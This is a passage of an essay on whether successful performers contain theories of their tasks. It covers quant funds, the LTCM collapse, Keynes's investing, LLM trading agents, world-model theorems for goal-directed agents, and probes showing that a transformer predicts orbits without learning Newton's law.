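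| Sharpe ratio | Years needed for *t* = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

A ratio of 0.5 is respectable, and roughly that of the American stock market over the long run. Yet even after 16 years, a manager with that much skill has only a 50% chance of having shown it, because bad luck may have lowered the ratio he achieved. The yearly returns in Zuckerman's book average 66% with a standard deviation of about 32 points, which gives Medallion a ratio of about 2 and, over 31 years, a *t* of about 11.

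The threshold of 2 is fair for a fund chosen in advance, but people usually hear about a fund because it did well. Among 100 managers with no skill, there is a 90% chance that at least one reaches 2. The luckiest of 1,000 will reach about 3.2 on average, and the luckiest of 10,000 about 3.9. A fund that kept up a ratio of 0.5 for 31 years would have a *t* of only 2.8, less than the average for the luckiest of 1,000 unskilled managers. Medallion's 11 is far too high for luck to explain, even after allowing for this selection.

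The same problem arises inside the firm. A computer that tests a million worthless patterns and keeps those with a *t* of 2 or more will keep about 23,000 of them. Traders can weed these out by requiring an explanation for each pattern, and those who don't have to rely on stricter thresholds and fresh data. Medallion's profits over three decades are excellent evidence that its patterns work as a whole, but much weaker evidence for any single one. The firm could be trading on a fair number of worthless patterns without knowing which they are.

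The formula is also reliable only if the years on record are a fair sample of what can happen. For example, a fund that sells earthquake insurance has a high ratio if its record contains no earthquake, because the record leaves out the losses an earthquake would cause.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, funds like Medallion suffered unprecedented losses, even though the overall market was fairly calm. Many of these funds held market-neutral portfolios, which means that they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others so that a general rise or fall would not affect them.

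In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of this type on the actual share prices. Without any borrowing, it lost about 7% over three days and regained most of that on the fourth. Khandani and Lo suspected that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded its money back after losses elsewhere. The selling lowered the prices of shares that such funds owned, and buying back the shares they had sold short raised those prices. Other funds with similar holdings then lost money and cut their positions too, which moved prices further.

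Khandani and Lo (2011) re-examined the episode using data on individual transactions. They dated a first, small sell-off to 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a larger one to 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market-makers, who normally stand ready to buy what others want to sell, also withdrew some of their money. This is inferred from prices, since nobody has published the accounts of a fund that started the selling, but it fits the timing and the quick recovery.

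Each fund had found its patterns by itself and could not tell from its own results how many others had found the same ones. Bets that had looked independent for years turned out to depend on who else was holding them. Medallion also lost heavily. According to Zuckerman, Peter Brown, one of its leading researchers, wanted to leave the system alone, while Simons decided to cut positions. Prices soon recovered, and Brown looked right. But he and Simons had the same past returns to go on, and those returns could not have shown whether the patterns had stopped working or other people were just selling in a hurry.

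The crowding persists. Goldman Sachs data in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) cover human stock-pickers, computer-driven funds and funds that mix strategies. Between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025, there was no day when all three kinds of fund fell by more than 0.8%. In 2026, there were three such days by mid-October.

### Theory without profit

Theory doesn't guarantee profit either. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that opened in 1994, had exceptional expertise in financial theory. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel memorial prize in economics for their work on valuing options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price).

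A typical LTCM trade involved two nearly identical American government bonds, one issued more recently than the other. Investors pay slightly more for the newer bond because it is easier to sell. LTCM sold the newer bond short, bought the older one and waited for the gap to close, as it usually does. The profit on each trade was tiny, so LTCM borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. After fees it made roughly 20%, 43%, 41% and 17% in its first four years. The *t*-statistic for those returns is well above 3.

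In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors worldwide rushed into whatever was easiest to sell. The gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened. A fund that borrows 25 times its capital loses all of it if its assets fall by about 4%, and LTCM lost more than $4 billion within months. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together a group of banks, which put in about $3.6 billion and took over the fund.

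The banks later closed LTCM's positions without a loss, so many of the price gaps evidently did close. The partners were mostly right about where prices would end up but badly wrong about how far they could stray first and how many other funds held the same trades. Option theory held up quite well, and traders still use it every day. It describes what an option should cost given certain assumptions and doesn't cover how much to borrow.

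Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long essay in 2024 about how quickly AI would advance, then started a fund, Situational Awareness, to invest on that view. Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star* (2026) reports that the fund was up 439% for the year by the end of June 2026, then lost 67% in July, when AI shares fell and its lenders called in loans of roughly four times its capital. Someone who invested in January would still have been about 78% ahead, but someone who invested in June after seeing the fund's record would have lost two thirds of their money. Neither the gain nor the loss is much evidence of whether the essay was right.

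The economist John Maynard Keynes is a more hopeful case. He managed the investments of King's College, Cambridge, from the early 1920s until his death in 1946, and Chambers and Dimson (2013), in *John Maynard Keynes, Investment Innovator*, reconstructed his record from the college archives. Keynes first tried to use his knowledge of the economy to predict the business cycle, moving money between shares, bonds and cash accordingly. His funds seriously lagged the British market at the end of the 1920s, according to Independent Investor's *Secrets Of Keynes’ Winning Ways Revealed* (2012), and he lost a lot of money in the crash of 1929, which he did not foresee.

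In the early 1930s Keynes changed his method. He largely stopped forecasting the economy and put large sums into a few companies that he thought he understood. His shares then began to beat the market consistently. LeCompte (2012), citing an early version of Chambers and Dimson's research, reports that he made 15.2% a year over the 22 years from 1924, against 8.1% for British shares. Soyantar (2026), in *Keynes Was Doing Buffett Before Buffett Was Born*, cites later figures of 16% a year and a margin of six points.

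By the calculation above, a margin of 7.1 points over 22 years gives a *t* of at least 2 if the margin typically varied by less than about 17 points from year to year. That is quite possible even for an investor as eccentric as Keynes, so he probably did have skill. But his skill was in judging companies, and it appeared only after he had stopped relying on economics.

His *General Theory* (1936), written in the years after the switch, gives a possible reason for this. He compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. A sensible competitor ignores his own taste and guesses what the others will choose, while they do the same. Similarly, an investor who correctly forecasts a recession can lose money if other investors expected a worse one. A good theory of markets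 may therefore imply that investors shouldn't bet on it, which is another reason not to rank economists by their profits.

### What publication does to a pattern

If Renaissance published its patterns, with explanations, people would trade on them and so change the prices that make up the patterns. If a share reliably rises on Mondays, for example, people who know this will buy it on Friday, and their buying will raise the price that day. Publishing the signs of diamonds does not change where the diamonds are. Rival prospectors may get to the mine first, but the signs remain as true as before.

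McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how far this happens. They collected 97 company characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns, such as size or a recent price rise. For each one, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. They then compared the portfolio's returns during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

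Three explanations of such a pattern lead to different predictions. If it was a statistical fluke, the profit should vanish as soon as the study's own data end. If it is a reward for bearing risk, the profit should continue after publication, because investors who dislike the risk will keep avoiding it. If it comes from investors' mistakes, the profit should last until publication and then shrink as people learn to exploit those mistakes.

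The average portfolio made 0.582% a month in the original data. Once McLean and Pontiff allowed for differences between the predictors, returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Flukes can account for at most the first drop, since some traders will have seen a draft. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining drop, at least 32 percentage points, to people reading the research and acting on it. This explanation is supported by the larger decline for patterns that were cheap to exploit and by the increase in trading in the affected shares after publication.

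McLean and Pontiff found that the patterns weakened but did not disappear, and they could rule out a total loss as firmly as no change. Risk and the cost of trading in small or volatile companies may each explain part of the remaining returns. They also found that once a pattern was published, its returns began to move more closely with those of other published patterns, presumably because the same funds were now trading all of them. A fund that gets its ideas from journals is therefore more exposed to a week like the one in August 2007.

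This weakens one step in the argument from success to theory. Even if someone extracted a complete and readable account from Medallion, it would start to go out of date once enough people read it. The Lucas critique in economics describes a related problem. More general theories hold up better. For example, one published theory of markets says that patterns caused by investors' mistakes fade once people know about them, and nobody can make money by trading until that theory stops being true.

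### A forecaster with 12,000 inputs

Economists have recently argued over a black box that, unlike Renaissance's Medallion, anyone can inspect. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argued against the old advice to forecast the stock market with a few well-chosen variables. They proved that, under their assumptions, simple models greatly understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They then tested this on American shares.

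The largest model in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* starts with 15 variables, such as the dividend yield and last month's return. It multiplies them by random numbers, adds them up and takes the sine and cosine of the result. It does this 6,000 times to get 12,000 new variables, called random Fourier features. Then it fits a regression to only 12 months of returns. With 12,000 coefficients and 12 data points, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the method chooses the one with the smallest coefficients. A strategy that used the forecasts to decide how much of the market to hold did well on later data, contrary to the textbook view that such a model would forecast very badly. An earlier version of the paper's abstract attributed much of this performance to a remarkable ability to predict recessions.

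Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the model does. With so many more features than months, its forecast has to be a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns:

forecast = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*r*₁₂.

The weights depend on how similar the 15 variables are today to what they were before each of those returns. The similarity is close to exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the two sets of values. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1, and almost nothing at 2. (The exact weights also correct for how similar the past months are to one another.)

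Most of these variables change slowly, so the months most like the present are the latest ones, and recent returns get the most weight. Traders call this momentum, which means buying what has lately gone up. When the variables become volatile, even recent months differ from the present, so the weights shrink and the strategy holds less of the market. Such variables tend to become volatile around recessions, which is enough to explain the apparent foresight.

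Nagel backed this up with three tests. A simple rule that gave steadily less weight to older returns, and held less when the variables were volatile, took nearly the same positions and did about as well. When he scrambled the 15 variables to remove most of their predictive content but kept their slow movement and their volatility, the big model's results hardly changed. When he altered the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls, the model kept taking momentum positions and lost money. If it had learned about momentum from its data, it would presumably have stopped taking those positions.

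By August 2025, Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, had counted at least six papers that challenged the result. Jonathan Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random numbers, so no investor could have earned them. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) compared the model with a forecast equal to the average past return. Against this benchmark, the model's apparent skill at timing the market disappeared.

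Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They have a fair point about the theory, because Nagel's tests concern a model that uses only 12 months of data at a time, and he accepts that the same method could search for real resemblances if it had decades of data. Even decades might not be enough, because the signal is so faint. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that forecasts of returns rarely account for more than 5% of their variation. For the 12-month model, Nagel's experiment with altered returns seems to me hard to rebut.

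The dispute is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get theories out of black boxes. Nagel took a model with 12,000 inputs and replaced it with an account that fits in a paragraph, and he could use that account to answer the new question of when the model would lose money. But the account is a theory of the model, and nothing in the model helps explain why momentum was profitable in the American stock market during those decades.

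### AI traders in 2026

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now trade shares as well. Unlike Medallion, they can explain financial theory fluently. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest that began in November 2025, in which several models traded American shares every hour with $10,000 of pretend money each. Being good at explaining financial concepts did not guarantee profitable trading.

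*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful test so far. Six models from four companies traded shares in 56 large American companies through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. Wang then separated each return into what the model earned by holding the market or well-known types of share and what remained, which investors call *alpha*. In 91 runs, no model had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year.

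One run is too short to prove much, since only an alpha of about 14% a year would have stood out from the noise. In an earlier set of 26 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, almost exactly what the square-root rule gives for a single year. Wang therefore also compared each of the 9,101 decisions to buy or sell with the same decision applied to a random company in the same industry on the same day. A model with no skill would average the 50th percentile, and these models averaged the 54th. They tended to buy companies with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the following week's returns. Removing the news, or replacing it with another company's, made no measurable difference to the models' profits.

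Wang also shows how easily a test can make a trader look skilled. A simple rule that bought on good headlines and sold short on bad ones seemed to make 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, but many of those headlines had come out after the market closed. When the rule could use only news already published at the time, it lost 0.07% per trade. A model can also look skilled because it remembers the test period. One model, given no data, could rank how shares had moved during parts of 2022 with a correlation of 0.69, because its training data covered that year.

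The six models were small or mid-sized, and they made one decision a week about some of the most closely studied companies in the world. Stronger models or less closely watched markets might give a different result. But trading with real money has not gone better so far. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 user-funded accounts in which AI agents traded cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and a later group that traded mostly with pretend money. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would go.

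Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge funds, has a better record with a fund that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions. Reuters reports that it gained 16.4% in 2026 up to 29 September and has made 13.2% a year since it began in late 2023. The firm's flagship fund made 18.4% in the first nine months of 2026, and in 2025 it made 34% against 11% for the machine-learning fund, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026). If cash paid about 4.5% a year over the period, the machine-learning fund's volatility would have to be below roughly 7% for its first three years of returns to reach a *t* of 2. The fund was also chosen as an example here, from many like it, because it did well.

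## Whether good performance requires a model of the task

The argument from success to theory starts from the premise that a good enough performer must contain a model of its task. Medallion's returns prove that its patterns work as a whole, but they don't settle whether the fund's computers contain a model of the market. Similarly, a catcher's success doesn't settle whether the catcher has a model of the ball's flight. The best-known attempts to prove the premise are a 1970 theorem about machines that keep things steady and a 2025 theorem about agents that pursue goals.

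### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that making a model is necessary, rather than optional, for regulating a system well. If they were right, the designer of an airport's traffic control could start by building a model, knowing the work would not be wasted. Neurologists would also know in advance that the brain must model its surroundings.

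A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the example of a thermostat that responds to changes in the temperature outside. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, which roughly means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. (A thermostat that always kept the room at 40°C would therefore be a perfect regulator.)

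Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Suppose that when it is 5°C outside, a thermostat sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes leaves it off, and the room ends up at different temperatures. The thermostat could make the outcomes less varied by always producing whichever of these temperatures is already more common overall. So the best regulator never varies its response to a given state in a way that changes the outcome. It may vary its response in ways that don't affect the outcome, but the simplest one doesn't. Its action is therefore a function of the system's state, and they call this function a model.

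The function can be trivial. Suppose a cellar stays at 12°C in any weather as long as its door is shut. The best regulator keeps the door shut. This policy assigns an action, always the same one, to every kind of weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues make this objection, pointing out that the regulator's policy could be a constant function. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives a different example, a regulator that copies the system's state unchanged. He also objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so it never has to infer the system's state.

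Conant and Ashby conceded that some of the best regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. They also admitted that "model" can be defined in so many ways that one could seem to prove almost anything by choosing the right definition. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that their definition leaves out prediction. A model has to make predictions that represent things in the system and that the agent can use, and a shut door makes no predictions. The theorem is true, but it gives the premise almost no support.

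### One task and many goals

Wentworth also proposed a fix, in which the regulator receives information in two parts. After the first part, it must decide what to remember, keeping as little as it can. The second part specifies which of many "games" it has to play.

Suppose the prospector surveys a valley in spring but learns only in summer what the company wants him to find. If it is always diamonds, he only has to remember the best place to dig, but if it might be diamonds, tin or water, he has to remember much more about the ground. Wentworth proved that, if the games are varied enough, the least a perfect player can remember is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given what it saw before learning which game it would play. The games are varied enough if, for any two different sets of probabilities, the best play differs in at least one game.

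This explains why the ball catchers don't need a model of the ball's flight. Their gaze rule is enough for their one task, though it doesn't predict where the ball will land. A person who might instead have to put a bucket at the landing spot and then stand clear could not rely on that rule.

Wentworth's result still requires perfect play and a memory with nothing superfluous in it. Few real performers have either.

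### The theorem of 2025

Richens and colleagues require neither. They consider a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change. The agent can reach every state from every other, and it always sees which state it is in. Each transition probability *P* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

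The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting these in order and allowing alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Each order has three sub-goals, so the goal has a *depth* of 3.

Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to *n*, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability, and that

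error in the estimate of *P* ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Their proof is a procedure for getting the estimate by giving the agent either-or choices. Suppose we don't know that the maintenance robot's repairs succeed 20% of the time on a major fault.

1. Choose a number of repair attempts, say ten, and a number *k*, starting from 0.
2. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then have *at most k* of its next ten repairs of major faults succeed, or press a right-hand button and then have *more than k* succeed.
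3. Note which button it presses. Nobody needs to wait for the repairs.
4. Raise *k* by one and ask again, until the robot switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*".
5. Divide that *k* by ten to get the estimate.

Each attempt involves two sub-goals, which are to try a repair on a major fault and then to get the specified result. The button adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. An ideal robot will press the button for whichever result is more likely:

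| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Ideal robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 89% | more than 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | more than 1 |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | at most 2 |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | at most 3 |

The robot switches at 2, which gives the right answer of 0.2. A worse robot may switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.5, it may choose the less likely result as long as that result is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 1, because 38% is more than half of 62%, and this would give an estimate of 0.1. It could not wait until 3, because 32% is slightly less than half of 68%.

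By repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome, an observer can recover the whole world model without looking inside the robot. The accuracy depends on how deep the goals are. For a probability of 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
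| 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, since guessing 0.5 for every probability would never be wrong by more than 0.5. Making the limit ten times smaller requires goals about a hundred times as deep. But if the goals are deep enough, even an agent that performs poorly must contain a lot of information about the probabilities. The limit for an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 5,001 is the same as for a perfect agent on goals of depth 51.

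The formula allows much larger relative errors for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error limit at depth 51 is about 0.006 even for a perfect agent, six times the probability. An agent can therefore perform perfectly on every goal up to that depth while treating a one-in-a-thousand disaster as impossible.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for *myopic* agents, whose goals must all come true at the next step. Even a perfect myopic agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for each transition probability.

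Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. When a myopic maintenance robot finds a major fault, it will call the engineer if repairing has a 20% chance of success and calling has a 60% chance. It will make the same choice if the chances are 2% and 6%. The formal proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. The conclusion doesn't depend on the actions having identical effects, because the differences between them can be almost zero without changing which action is best.

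A doctor who always picks the treatment most likely to work by morning might know only how the treatments rank. To show that he knows more, he would have to succeed at goals that depend on how often each treatment works.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They used a simpler set of questions than the one above, comparing a run of successes with a run of failures. The procedure used only the agents' choices.

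The average error fell from 0.171, for the least experienced agents and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for the most experienced agents and goals of depth 200. Goals deeper than 200 hardly reduced it further. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. An agent estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries would typically be off by about 0.03, so the procedure probably recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

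Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average. But this is weak evidence that good performers must have models, because Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The test shows that the procedure can recover a model that is already there, but not that an agent built without one would acquire it.

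### Betting on frequencies

The proof depends mostly on the robot's first move, when it presses a button. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent could move at random after that and still do as well as possible, because the goals have no deadline. The agent only has to judge correctly which of two results is more likely.

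Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls such choices bets, which seems right. If someone always bets correctly on whether a coin will land heads more than 40 times in 100, more than 41 times, and so on, he knows roughly how often it lands heads. The theorem is sound, but it is less surprising because the agent's "general" competence includes being good at these bets. A robot could be very good at repairing machines but very bad at predicting how many of its next ten repairs will work.

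The robot also has to bet before it can practise. Many people succeed in an unfamiliar place by trial and error. They may end up with a model, but they didn't need one to start, and they would lose many of these bets on the first day.

Cifuentes and Nayebi both extend the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. Cifuentes requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or choice would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Nayebi requires only low *average* regret on the bets. For example, if one side of a bet wins 75% of the time, an agent with a regret of 10% on that bet can pick the wrong side at most 15% of the time. Low average regret is a more realistic condition than a guarantee for every goal, and it helps explain why the test with 20 states worked.

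Cifuentes and Nayebi also deal with agents that see only part of their world, which Richens and colleagues did not settle. Cifuentes proves that the result still holds, but only if the goals refer to the true states, including ones that the agent can't recognise. An agent may then achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and every state looks the same, a perfect agent doesn't need to know anything about the transition probabilities. Nayebi shows that an agent that does well must keep two histories distinct in memory when they call for clearly different bets. No theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

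### What "containing" a model means

Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A list of the right first move for every goal would encode the same probabilities, but a machine that looked up its moves in the list would not be planning. In this sense, "the agent contains a model" means that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices.

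The procedure produces a table of probabilities, with 2,000 entries even for the small test world. The person asking the questions must already have names for the states and actions, so he can't learn a new concept from the procedure, as he might from a geologist who explained what kind of rock to look for.

Nayebi shows that even perfectly accurate success rates leave some questions unanswered. Suppose the robot tries to repair a major fault and fails. The success rates don't show whether the engineer would have fixed that machine, because the two methods might work on the same machines or on different ones. Answering that question requires knowing why each method fails when it does, and success at the goals doesn't guarantee that the agent knows this.

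### Which performers meet the conditions

A small group of research programs comes closest to meeting the conditions. These programs take instructions in linear temporal logic, the formal language Richens and colleagues use to state their goals, and can carry out new instructions without further training. Even these programs are imperfect, so researchers would have to test whether a particular one meets the conditions.

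Most famous black boxes are further from meeting the conditions of these theorems. Medallion has one goal, and the patterns it trades on fade as other people find them. A chess program sees the whole board and plays by fixed rules, but normally its only goal is to win. Our prospector looks only for diamonds. Any of them may contain a model, but these theorems don't prove it. An experienced farmer is a better candidate because he pursues many goals over many seasons, although he sees only part of what is happening in his soil.

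AI agents built on large language models also pursue a huge range of multi-step goals. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, claims only that agents in general often need to capture how their surroundings behave to act well, even if nobody trains them to model it. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) argues that agents that can carry out intentions common to many tasks must encode a predictive model of part of the world.

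A partial model is probably the most we can expect, because real agents are uneven. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent is less than perfect, and its moves depend only on its goal and the present state, no δ below 1 can hold for it at every depth, because errors build up over long goals. For example, a robot that does 90% as well as possible at one step, and must succeed at that step fifty times in a row, does only about 0.5% as well as possible overall. Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds at any depth where the agent meets its condition, but giving such an agent ever deeper goals cannot make the theorem's estimates ever more accurate.

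Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. Where an agent does well on goals that depend on a single transition, its choices put tighter limits on that transition's probability than the 2025 formula does. In one comparison at depth 100, their limit on the error was 0.0067, compared with 0.053 from the older formula. But the check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so we can use it to decide where to trust an agent but not to learn anything new about the world. They also proved that where an agent does badly, there is always a false model under which the same behaviour would count as good.

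They illustrated this with an agent in a maze of 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the same agent often went round in circles.

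## Accurate prediction without the law behind it

None of these theorems covers a system that only predicts. A neural network that forecasts planets' positions has a single task and no goals to choose between, so we can only find out whether it contains the law behind its forecasts by testing it. Planets make a good test because astronomers once predicted their positions very well without knowing the law.

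In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately but covered little else. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation (1687) gives the force between any two bodies:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, it implies Kepler's ellipses. It also answers questions that Kepler's rules don't. For example, if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would have just enough speed to escape.

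### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict planets' orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position in each record. The transformer had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

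The model's predictions for solar systems that were not in its training data had an R² above 0.9999, so they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

This accuracy doesn't show how the network makes its predictions, so Vafa and colleagues devised a test called an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour one way of filling gaps when the examples allow several. Suppose we put red or blue stakes at five sites, by a secret rule that depends only on the rock below, and ask the prospector to guess the colours for fifty other sites. Five stakes don't settle the rule, so we can't mark his guesses right or wrong. But if we play many rounds with different rules, and he always gives sites on the same rock the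 same colour, he is evidently sorting them by rock, whereas always giving sites with the same trees the same colour would show that he is sorting them by trees.

For the orbits, the equivalent of the rock is the *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. In Newtonian mechanics, the state determines everything that happens next. The probe works as follows:

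1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of the numbers in it.
2. Calculate this quantity for 100 examples.
3. Retrain a copy of the network on those examples.
4. Have the copy predict the quantity for new orbits.
5. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples, and record which orbits keep getting similar predictions.
6. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that has the true state as its input.

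The network did not organise orbits by their Newtonian state. It often made different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state, and similar predictions for orbits with very different states.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network to predict gravitational force. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor. They then retrained it on about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. To find a formula that matched its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a computer search that tries many formulas and favours short ones that fit well. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions.

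| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Yet the test was fairly easy, because the training data included two true forces from every system in the test. The masses stay the same within a system, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. The oracle only looked up the two known cases with the most similar states, and the same search, applied to its predictions, found Newton's law in all five samples.

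These five formulas may only show that no simple law fits the network's predictions, which is still a clear failure. They probably aren't five laws that the network contains, because one retrained network made all the predictions and this kind of search returns a formula for any set of numbers.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, then asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

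### Enough of the board

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc on an 8×8 board and turns over any opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's own. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the moves of 20 million games, without giving them the board positions. The networks' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time.

When the researchers retrained networks to reconstruct the board, the results often contained mistakes, but the mistaken board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The inductive bias probe gave a similar result. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at distinguishing different boards that allowed the same moves. Predicting the next move doesn't require distinguishing such boards, although the difference may matter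 later in the game.

Training on Othello moves seems to teach a transformer something useful about the board that the probe doesn't detect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.84 on the probe at distinguishing boards, while the trained one scored 0.62, and the two were about equally good at treating identical boards alike. But when Vafa and colleagues retrained both to judge which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

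### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to its design. One problem was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with a random code for each bin. Neighbouring bins had codes no more alike than distant ones, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's codes, the best straight-line fit had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate distances accurately, so it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

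Using fewer bins improves the map. In a simpler one-dimensional experiment, doubling the number of bins meant the network needed about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Another solution is to skip the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. With ordinary numbers, small errors build up when the network's predictions become its next inputs, and the predicted planet often ends up in the sun or flies off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins for every amount of data they tried.

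Even then, the network predicted the next position by fitting an ellipse to as many as 100 past positions, not by using Newton's laws. The force appeared clearly only when Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions.

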